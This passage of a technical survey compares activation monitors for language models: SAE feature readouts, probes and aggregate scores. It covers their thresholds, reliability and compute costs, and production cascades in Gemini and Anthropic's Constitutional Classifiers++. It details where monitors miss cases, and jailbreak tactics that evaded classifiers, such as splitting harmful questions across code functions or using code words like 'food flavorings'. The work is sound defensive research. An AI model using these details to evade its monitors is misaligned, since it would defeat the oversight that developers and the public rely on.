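People write Serbian in either Latin or Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a sentence can change script while every word stays the same. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to test feature names in Google's Gemma-3-27B, with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both scripts.

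The test covered features that had automatically generated names describing subject matter and were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. Karne counted how often these features stayed at zero on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
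| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

An operator who tested only in English would choose layer 53, which has the most misses in Serbian. One feature in layer 40, named "Olympic athletes", responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic.

Part of the gap between languages comes from the selection, because every feature had to respond to an English and a Russian version to enter the test. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, and at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Feature names from a different language model gave almost the same ratio. Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training, which fits the order of the results but is unproven.

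A monitor's threshold is above zero, so at the same token it would miss at least as many cases as the table shows. But Karne read only the last token of each sentence, and a monitor that reads every token might detect the feature at an earlier one. A related feature may have been active instead, which would help a classifier that uses many features but not an alarm based on only one.

#### Intervention

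An operator can also change a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as its name implies. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) makes this the third of five stages. The first two are to state in advance what would count as detection and to extract candidate features. The fourth is to repeat the tests under changed conditions, and the fifth is to combine the readout with other checks and estimate its cost in use.

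The experiment used GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". For each of 16 names, an SAE with 1,024 features had at least one feature that was strongly active when that person was the recipient and only weakly active when they were the giver.

Removing one such feature lowered the model's preference for the right name (the difference between its scores for the two names) by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8, and hardly affected sentences about other people. The features therefore did some of what their names suggest. But when Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of sentences, so it must have other ways to work out the answer. A readout on one feature could miss cases where the model uses another of these ways.

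Among the ten features that Munigety examined, those more selective for the recipient tended to have less effect when removed (correlation −0.56). Ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the result is a reason not to choose readouts by selectivity alone.

When the sentences changed to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a book to", the features stayed strongly active and still separated the test cases perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the average effect of removing a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The false positive rate at a fixed threshold rose from 1% to 4%, and to 3% when only the places and objects were new. So a readout can remain a good detector after its influence on the model has halved, but its threshold may need adjusting.

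For eight names the SAE hadn't seen in training, none of the ten best features was the most active. Three other features responded instead, each to several names. Readouts for the original names would have missed the new names, although the SAE had features that covered them.

These results come from a very small model and sentences built from templates. A larger model may use a feature more heavily or in more varied ways. For monitoring, an intervention is most useful for checking whether a feature causes the behavior it is named after. If removing a "deception" feature leaves deceptive replies unchanged, the feature may still detect them, but the operator shouldn't describe it as the source of the deception.

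#### Retraining

If a feature is a stable part of how a model represents text, it should reappear when someone retrains the monitor. Probes usually pass this test. Carmichael trained the same probe from 20 random starting points, and the scores had an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.993.

SAE features do much worse. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the directions that detect features and once using those that rebuild the activation. A feature counted as recovered if both methods chose the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7. The table gives the share recovered for two types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

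| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the smaller SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as the full one, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features will reappear. The results are better on a looser test, which counts a feature if both methods choose the same partner for it, however low the similarity. At 50 million tokens, 83% of the BatchTopK features passed. But such partners can have unrelated names. In one moderately similar pair, the small SAE's feature responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

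The experiment varied the amount of training data, not the random starting point. Earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues cite found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points also learn substantially different features. An operator who retrains an SAE should therefore treat the old feature names and thresholds as invalid until new tests confirm them.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which disappear on retraining tend to lie in subspaces that reappear, so the information they carry may survive. This favours aggregate scores, because a total over a subspace can stay the same while every named readout in it changes, as in the earlier example of the turned directions.

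The advantage may be small in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. Stable features contribute the most to both and are better candidates for named readouts anyway.

### From a ranking score to an alarm

Researchers usually report AUROC, but an alarm depends on a single threshold near the top of the harmless scores, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still fail at that threshold. Suppose 8% of harmless exchanges score above every harmful one and the other 92% score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold with a 5% false positive rate lies within the top 8% of harmless scores, so it catches no harmful exchanges.

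Gao observed a similar failure in the test with hidden instructions. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times, and the monitor had to predict from the agent's activations whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instruction. A probe on the average activation reached an AUROC of 0.922 across attempts. But at the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the attacker succeeded at least once, and at the 10% threshold it flagged four. A probe on the last token flagged 20 of them at the 10% threshold, but its actual false positive rate was 18.7%.

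The experiment had only 38 positive cases and one type of attack, so it can't show how often activation monitors fail this way. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and therefore labels the evidence insufficient.

A probe's detection can improve while its overall ranking gets worse. On the refusal dataset, Gao trained a probe to do well only at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A version for the 5% threshold lowered recall, so the method doesn't reliably improve detection.

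The false positive rate also depends on whether the operator counts each action or each task as one case. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each action, and the alarms are independent, a harmless task has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm over ten actions and a 64% chance over twenty. Reviewers deal with whole tasks, so the operator should take the highest score from each task and use those scores to set the threshold.

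### Do activations add anything to the visible text?

In principle, a model's activations carry no information about the outcome beyond what is in the text, provided that the text includes everything the model received. Gao states this as a formal result. A model with fixed weights always computes the same activations from the same text, so a reader with unlimited computing power could work them out. This also applies to deliberation that never appears in the model's output, since the model computes it from the text.

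Real text monitors have limited training data and computing power, so activations can still help them. The table gives the recall of Gao's monitors with text, activations or both. The high-stakes requests come from McKenzie and colleagues.

| Target | Threshold set for | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 5% | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| High-stakes request | 10% | 67% | 65% | 74% |
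| Coming refusal | 5% | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Coming refusal | 10% | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Hidden instruction obeyed | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Hidden instruction obeyed | 10% | 58% | 53% | 58% |

Activations helped most with detecting high-stakes requests at the 5% threshold. The text monitor for these requests used only word patterns, so a stronger one might have closed some of the gap. At the 10% threshold, the gain from using both activations and text was small enough to be due to chance. For refusals and hidden instructions, the text monitor also had forecasts from a larger language model. Activations still improved the detection of refusals but added nothing for hidden instructions.

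An operator has to compare an activation monitor with the best available text monitor, on the same cases and at the same point in the exchange. Beating a word-based classifier shows that the activations contain usable information, but a better text monitor might catch the same cases.

### Rare targets

Even accurate monitors produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

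For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Certifying that rate takes about 33,000 independent harmless exchanges by Gao's rule. The higher threshold needed to reach it also lowers recall. In the earlier example, a named readout caught 75% of cases that shifted it by 3 standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 0.009%, it would catch about 23%.

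Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost and what a missed case costs. In the last of the five stages, Munigety calculates the expected cost per exchange as

*p*(1 − recall) × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

where *p* is the share of target cases. The example is a system that drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. Munigety assumes that 2% of drafts contain this error, that a miss costs $50 and that reviewing a correct draft costs $0.42. Without a monitor, errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. With the best threshold on the GPT-2 features, the calculated cost is $8.96.

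This 99% saving is calculated from assumed costs and an assumed error rate, not measured. The monitor tests described didn't involve confused names. The positive cases were sentences in which a feature's name was the right answer, and the negative cases were sentences without that name. The tests therefore show that the features detect a name, which is much easier than detecting that the model has picked the wrong one.

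The formula is still useful with other numbers. At the same prices and an error rate of 2%, the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate reduces the cost per 1,000 exchanges from $1,000 to about $104. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the cost is $4.70 with the monitor and $5.00 without it, and the saving disappears if a review costs 46 cents instead of 42. But a missed cyber attack would cost far more than $50, so an operator might accept a hundred false alarms for each real one.

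## What does each cost while the model is running?

Both kinds of monitor take little compute, and a short list of named readouts usually takes less than a sum over many subspaces. The exception is computing every feature of a large SAE, which a monitor can often avoid. Getting activations out of the serving software takes more time than the arithmetic, and reviewers' time probably costs more than either.

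### Counting the arithmetic

A dense language model uses all its parameters for every token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 140 billion operations per token. If each of its activations has 8,192 numbers, a dot product between an activation and one direction takes about 16,000 operations, so a monitor at one layer adds about that many per token for each direction it reads.

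| Monitor | Directions | Operations per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named linear readouts | 50 | 0.8 million | 0.0006% |
| Sum over 100 subspaces of 10 directions | 1,000 | 16 million | 0.01% |
| Whitened sum over the whole space | 8,192 | 134 million | 0.1% |
| Full SAE, 65,536 features | 65,536 | 1.1 billion | 0.8% |
| Full SAE, about a million features | 1,048,576 | 17 billion | 12% |

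Projection takes nearly all of the 16 million operations, and separate readouts need it too. Squaring and adding the 1,000 readings takes only about 2,000 operations. Combining the readings into one number therefore saves no computation. A sum over 1,000 directions takes about as much computation as 1,000 named readouts and twenty times as much as fifty. A sum can still need less computation than separate readouts if it uses few directions. The whitened sum over 15 directions that Rachmil and colleagues used would take about 0.25 million operations here.

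These percentages are larger for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. If 10 billion of the 70 billion parameters were active per token, the million-feature SAE would add 86% instead of 12%.

Pooling can further reduce the computation linear readouts need. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives approximate operation counts for a whole exchange of *L* tokens, with activations of *H* numbers, and compares them with the count for a separate text monitor of *P* parameters. The last column shows the counts for 1,000 tokens, activations of 8,192 numbers and a text monitor of 8 billion parameters.

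| Monitor | Formula | Operations per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 2*H* | 16,000 |
| Probe on the average activation | *LH* + 2*H* | 8.2 million |
| Probe with a rolling average of scores | 2*LH* + 2*L* | 16.4 million |
| Attention probe | 4*LH* + 5*L* | 32.8 million |
| Text monitor | 2*PL* | 16 trillion |

The probe on the average activation adds up the activations and takes a single dot product at the end. Fifty linear readouts can share that average, which brings their total to about 9 million operations per exchange, compared with 819 million if each scores every token. An aggregate score can't use this shortcut because it has to square its readings at each token before averaging. With 1,000 directions, it takes 16 billion operations over the same exchange, a thousandth of what the text monitor needs.

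### Reading one feature without the rest

An operator can read one SAE feature without computing the others if the SAE's activation function, the rule that turns a raw reading *z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ into a feature strength, uses only that feature's reading. This is true of ReLU SAEs, which set negative readings to zero and keep the others, and of JumpReLU SAEs, which keep a reading only if it exceeds a cutoff. Reading fifty features from a million-feature SAE of either type therefore takes 0.8 million operations, the same as running fifty probes.

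A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest readings and sets all others to zero. If *k* is 2, an operator who wants to read the "fraud" feature will see zero unless its reading is one of the two largest.

| Raw readings | "Fraud" under TopK | "Fraud" under JumpReLU, cutoff 3 |
|---|---|---|
| fraud 4, banking 6, letters 2 | 4 | 4 |
| fraud 4, banking 6, letters 5 | 0 | 4 |

The "fraud" reading is 4 in both rows, but TopK removes it from the second row because the "letters" reading has risen. The monitor must therefore compute all the other features to determine whether TopK keeps "fraud".

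Tillman and Mossing avoided this with the fixed cutoff described earlier. They then selected the features that differed most between positive and negative examples. Classifiers worked best with roughly 1,000 of the half a million features, though ten gave competitive results for harassment when training data were plentiful. On the 70-billion-parameter model, computing 1,000 features would take 16 million operations, as many as the sum over 100 subspaces.

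They also tried using the raw readings with no activation function. With max-pooling over tokens, the classifiers did about as well as before, so they didn't need the competition between features. An alarm on a single feature might need it, because the feature's name comes from texts where it stayed active after the competition, and its raw reading can also be high on texts where the competition would have removed it. An operator who switches to raw readings should test the name and the threshold again.

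The shortcut doesn't work for a score that combines all of an SAE's features, such as the "energy score" described earlier, because computing that score requires every feature, whatever the activation function.

A monitor can also use the Jacobian lens to read only selected words. *jacobian-lens*, the code that accompanies *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, scores the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 1.8 billion operations per token processed, or 1.3% of the model's own. An operator interested in fifty words can instead multiply their fifty rows of the unembedding matrix by the averaged Jacobian once, before the monitor runs. This takes about 134 million operations per word, a thousandth of what the model uses on a single token. The running monitor then needs one dot product per word for each token.

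Precomputing works for an alarm on a word's score but not on its rank, because the monitor must score the whole vocabulary to check whether, for example, "fraud" is among the ten most active words.

### Memory and serving software

Operation counts leave out the time hardware spends moving data. To generate a token, the processor must read the model's weights from memory, about 140 GB for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. This transfer often limits generation speed more than the arithmetic does. A million-feature SAE adds 17 GB to read, while fifty directions add 0.8 MB. Serving many users at once shares each read among them, but the SAE still occupies 17 GB of memory that could have held their conversations.

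A separate guard model also takes up memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a peak memory use of 6.5 to 7.0 GB with probes attached, close to what the model uses alone, and 8.0 to 22.8 GB with a separate guard model in front of it.

Small monitors also add a delay that barely depends on their size. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used a linear probe to predict, before a model starts its reply, whether it needs a tool. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe read 663,552 numbers from every layer at once and added 0.69 milliseconds. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it read 59,392 numbers and added 0.38 milliseconds. The larger input had eleven times as many numbers but took less than twice as long, probably because most of the time is spent extracting the activations and starting a separate computation.

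The larger probe's dot product takes about 1.3 million operations, a hundred-thousandth of the number the model performs for one token. But generating a token takes 5 to 50 milliseconds by the same paper's figures, so adding 0.69 milliseconds to every token would slow generation by 1.4% to 14%. The paper's probe avoids this by running once per request.

Extraction can be much faster than that. Gao timed the capture of one layer in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where a forward pass takes about 26 milliseconds. The delay was too small to measure for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. Neither result includes the time to run a probe on the captured layer. Chen measured 0.7% to 1.6% per token for Lingtai's 161 reference points.

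The best evidence that a per-token monitor can add little overhead comes from *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by the security laboratory of the Chinese company Ant Group. It describes a probe that reads three layers at every token and scores the user's intent, the safety of the reply and the risk of false statements. The probe has its own attention block, so it does far more arithmetic than a linear readout. The laboratory built it into SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, and reports less than 0.5% overhead. How a monitor connects to the serving software can therefore affect overhead more than how many directions it reads.

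An operator also needs access to the activations. A company that buys another developer's model as a service usually receives only text. It can replay the text through an open model and monitor that model's activations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* did this with exchanges from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which it ran through Qwen2.5-32B. At two operations per parameter, that replay takes about twenty times as much computation per token as running the original model. The paper notes that the efficiency advantage of probes no longer directly applies. The activations also show how the open model represents the text, not how the original model produced it.

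### Delay and storage

Aggregate scores and named readouts are both available as soon as a token passes the monitored layer. How soon an alarm follows depends mostly on the pooling rule, which combines scores across tokens. Suppose each of a reply's first 500 tokens scores 0 and each harmful token after that scores 8. A moving average with *α* = 0.5 rises to 4, 6 and 7, so a threshold of 6.5 sets off an alarm at the third harmful token. A mean over the reply so far, with a threshold of 1, sets off an alarm only at the 72nd.

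SingProbe's developers tested delay directly, with a benchmark of replies that start out safe and turn harmful partway through. They compared each token's score with labels marking where the harm began, using this benchmark, a larger version of it, and one older dataset. SingProbe's AUROC averaged 0.948, compared with 0.899 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model that also reads replies as they appear. Most of the gap comes from the developers' own benchmark, and the two were level on the older dataset. The tests averaged the score for the user's intent over a reply of up to 512 tokens, so in that form it arrives too late to block a request before the model answers.

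Text monitors can run alongside the reply to avoid delaying it, but the user may then read a harmful answer before the alarm. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, OpenAI sometimes does this with its safety reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content is allowed.

Neither kind of activation monitor needs to keep old activations while a reply is in progress. A maximum or a moving average needs one or two stored numbers per readout. Attention probes seem to need more, because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones, but Kramár and colleagues show that two numbers per head are enough: the weighted average so far, *A*, and the total weight so far, *Z*. When a token arrives with weight *q* and value *v*, the update is

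*Z*′ = *Z* + *q* and *A*′ = *A* + (*q*/*Z*′)(*v* − *A*)

If the weighted average so far, *A*, is 2 and the total weight so far, *Z*, is 1, a token with weight 3 and value 6 raises the total weight to 4. The new average is *A*′ = 2 + (3/4) × (6 − 2) = 5, the same as (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4. The monitor can then discard the token's activation.

The number of readings makes a difference in logging. At two bytes per number, a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens produce 2 GB of aggregate scores, 100 GB of readings from fifty named readouts, or 16 TB of full activations from one layer. An operator can apply a new direction to old traffic using the stored full activations, but with the smaller logs has to run the text through the model again. Detailed logs also raise a privacy problem, as Chen warns that stored readings can identify a particular past run.

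### Prompting, probes and SAEs

In April 2025, Tillman and Mossing compared monitoring methods by how much computation and how many training labels each needed. Using a version of ChatGPT-4o, they tested how well the methods detected harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The simplest method was to ask the model, for example, whether a passage contained harassment, and compare its scores for "Yes" and "No". A "prompted probe" used the same question but applied a trained classifier to the activation at the end of the question.

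| Method | Extra computation per passage | Training labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | A further pass through the model | None | Strong baseline |
| Probe on raw activations | Almost none | Many | Better than asking, given enough labels |
| Prompted probe | A further pass through the model | Some | Best when labels were scarce |
| Probe on SAE features | Little, after training the SAE | Many | Mostly better than raw probes |

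All three kinds of probe detected wrong answers much better than direct questions did. Combining methods improved detection only a little. SAE probes trained on English did worse in other languages than raw probes that performed equally well in English. Prompted probes transferred well to other languages.

A model can check a passage for many categories with less compute if each question comes entirely after the passage, because it can process the passage once and reuse the result. With a passage of 1,000 tokens and fifty questions of 30 tokens each, it processes 2,500 tokens. If part of each question comes before the passage, the model must reprocess the passage for every question, for a total of more than 50,000 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the whole question after the passage worked almost as well. On the 70-billion-parameter model, processing the 2,500 tokens would still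 take 350 trillion operations, about 400,000 times as many as fifty linear readouts at every token.

The comparison left out a common alternative, a small model fine-tuned for moderation. Tillman and Mossing say that in an informal comparison, one such model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks. Also, when they asked a model directly, they didn't let it reason before answering. Reasoning might have improved its results.

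Later work tries to use more computation only where it helps. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) starts with a linear score and adds higher-order terms, which multiply entries of the activation together, only while the classification remains uncertain. On Gemma 3 27B, this often matched the full classifier while using only slightly more parameters on average than a linear probe. Kramár and colleagues and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) report that combining probes with language-model classifiers greatly reduces computation. None of this work, including the newer measurements of delay and memory described above, timed an aggregate score against named readouts on the same serving system, so that comparison still relies on operation counts.

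### Costs outside inference

A probe needs labelled examples for each name. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber-attack probes on 3,175 prompts, and had cybersecurity experts select and label the short attack prompts. Labelling single tokens is harder. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, a model continued each reply from every token, and the label depended on how many continuations were unsafe. With eight continuations per token, a 500-token reply would need 4,000 continuations. SingProbe uses one label per reply and gives more weight in training to the tokens with the highest predicted risk, so the harmless opening of an unsafe reply has less influence on what the probe learns as unsafe.

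Training on long exchanges also takes more resources. At two bytes per number, the activations of a single million-token exchange fill 16 GB at one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model. Kramár and colleagues needed 22 times as many resources to train on such exchanges as on short ones. Better pooling made most of those extra resources unnecessary. One probe trained only on short prompts had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for a probe trained on long prompts too.

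The operator has to refit the monitor after a model update, and the designs differ far more in the compute this takes than in the compute they use during inference. Gao's rule requires 299 harmless exchanges for one summed signal at a 1% false positive rate, which is 0.3 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per exchange. Certifying fifty readouts one by one takes about fifty times as many tokens. Labels belong to texts, so an operator can reuse them and refit a probe on 3,175 examples by running about 3 million tokens through the new model. SingProbe's developers fitted separate probes to 29 open models.

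SAEs take much more work to replace. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations, for one layer of one model. Repeating that training would take nearly 50,000 times as many tokens as refitting the probe, and someone would then have to name and test the features again.

The Jacobian lens needs only 1,000 prompts, but the most direct way to compute the Jacobian takes one backward pass per prompt for each output number. For a model with 8,192-number activations, that is 8,192 passes per prompt and about 8 million in all, though a single run can cover every layer.

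Reviewers' time is probably the largest cost, and Gao points out that the monitor tests didn't measure it. If generation costs $1 per million tokens, a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each cost $1,000. A monitor with 1% overhead adds $10. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also produces about 10,000 false alarms, which cost about $4,200 to review at the 42 cents each that Munigety assumed.

An aggregate alarm doesn't show the reviewer what triggered it, so each review may take longer. If reviews took twice as long, the extra $4,200 would be 420 times the cost of running the monitor. At these prices, even a million-feature SAE with 12% overhead would recover its running cost if its feature names shortened reviews by 3%. The names would have to be right often enough, though, because a reviewer who starts from a wrong name may take longer than one who starts with none.

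## How can the two be combined, and what do production systems use?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both monitor production traffic with activation probes that serve as named readouts, each trained on labelled examples of one kind of harm. The probe screens the traffic and a language model checks the doubtful cases. No AI developer seems to have reported using an unlabelled aggregate score on live traffic, although one could be doing so privately. An aggregate makes a poor first stage for many harms, but it can be useful alongside named readouts or on batches of past traffic.

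### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first passes on. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and the first stage has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It passes on 90 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones. A second stage that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives finds about 86 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless ones it receives, it produces 500 false alarms, where a single monitor with a 1% rate would produce 10,000. (The 1% may be optimistic, since harmless exchanges that get past the first stage tend to be the ones that look like attacks.)

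The cascade's recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on the harmful exchanges passed to it. If the first stage has 30% recall, the cascade can find at most 30 of the 100 harmful exchanges, however good the second stage is. An operator therefore sets the first threshold low, because a false positive there only triggers one more check, while a harmful exchange missed there never reaches the second stage.

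### Gemini's cyber-attack probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their 3,175 training examples were 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn conversations. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, so the tests included hard negatives, such as a request to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

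#### Long prompts

The training examples included no long prompts, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens. The researchers tested the probes on long inputs by surrounding harmless coding requests and attack requests with public code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks, and an attention probe missed 88%. The attention probe's token weights are shares of a fixed total, so even a heavily weighted token can lose its influence in a long prompt. A token with 2,000 times the weight of an ordinary one accounts for 67% of the total in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.2% in a prompt of a million.

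The MultiMax probe avoids this by replacing each weighted average with a maximum:

*f* = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the activation at token *j* after a small neural network has transformed it, and *v*ₕ is a learned direction for head *h*, one of several scorers that run in parallel. Extra code can't dilute a maximum, but each extra token is another chance for a high score to occur by accident. One MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

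The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. So an attack still stands out in a long prompt, and a single stray token sets off an alarm only if it outweighs its neighbours. The table compares this design with the others. The rewritten attacks are prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as stories.

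| Monitor | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
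| Rolling means (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

No design was best on every test. The moving average did well on attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

To rank the monitors, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one weighted average, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a hard negative. The selected probe's error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier version of the average gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight, and the probe had the lowest error, at 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash and 0.94% for Pro. They dropped that version because it led to thresholds that missed too many attacks. Whether a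 probe beats a language model at this task depends partly on how much a missed attack matters to the operator.

#### The cascade and its cost

The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to Flash. To set the thresholds, the researchers start by sending every prompt to Flash. They then gradually let the probe decide the prompts with the lowest or highest scores, each time choosing the end where this adds less error per call to Flash avoided.

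The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. A cascade that sends about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, presumably because Flash makes mistakes on some prompts that the probe confidently gets right.

Kramár and colleagues put the cost of a cascade that beats Flash at roughly a fiftieth of using Flash for everything. This doesn't quite fit with sending on 8% of prompts, which would cost about a twelfth if those prompts were of average length. An appendix gives the share sent on in the same setting as about 3%, which would cost about a thirty-third. The saving is large in any case, but operators who need a budget should measure it on their own traffic.

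The margin over Flash is less certain than the saving. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers drew the cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data. They argue that varying only one parameter this way does little harm.

They also note that the main experiments cover only cyber misuse and only the user's input, so the results don't show whether a probe could stop a reply partway through. The probes read one middle layer, and the researchers didn't compare them with probes that read every layer. They add that the new designs do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets, not live use.

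### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used two separate text classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%. Attackers also got round it by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that its answer looked harmless by itself.

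Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. This made the code words easier to recognise but used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of separate input and output classifiers. The next version added a smaller text classifier in front of the exchange classifier, and the production system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced that smaller classifier with a linear probe.

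#### How the production system works

The probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives +3 and the classifier −4, the result is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15. With a final threshold of 0, the classifier's score would narrowly outweigh the probe's. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe also raised more false alarms than the text classifiers on harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to refuse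 requests based on its score alone.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token. A harmful answer may open with a paragraph of ordinary chemistry that could equally begin a harmless one. Because similar text appears under both labels, standard training would push the probe towards uncertain scores for that paragraph. Anthropic weights each token's contribution to the training loss in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. A token at +3 then counts about 400 times as much as one at −3. Scoring the opening paragraph as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

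#### Results

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computation, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
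| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. In a one-month trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

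Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with its later implementation of that design, at 0.073%. The cascade without a probe refused slightly less often than the one with it, so the probe's main benefit is lower cost.

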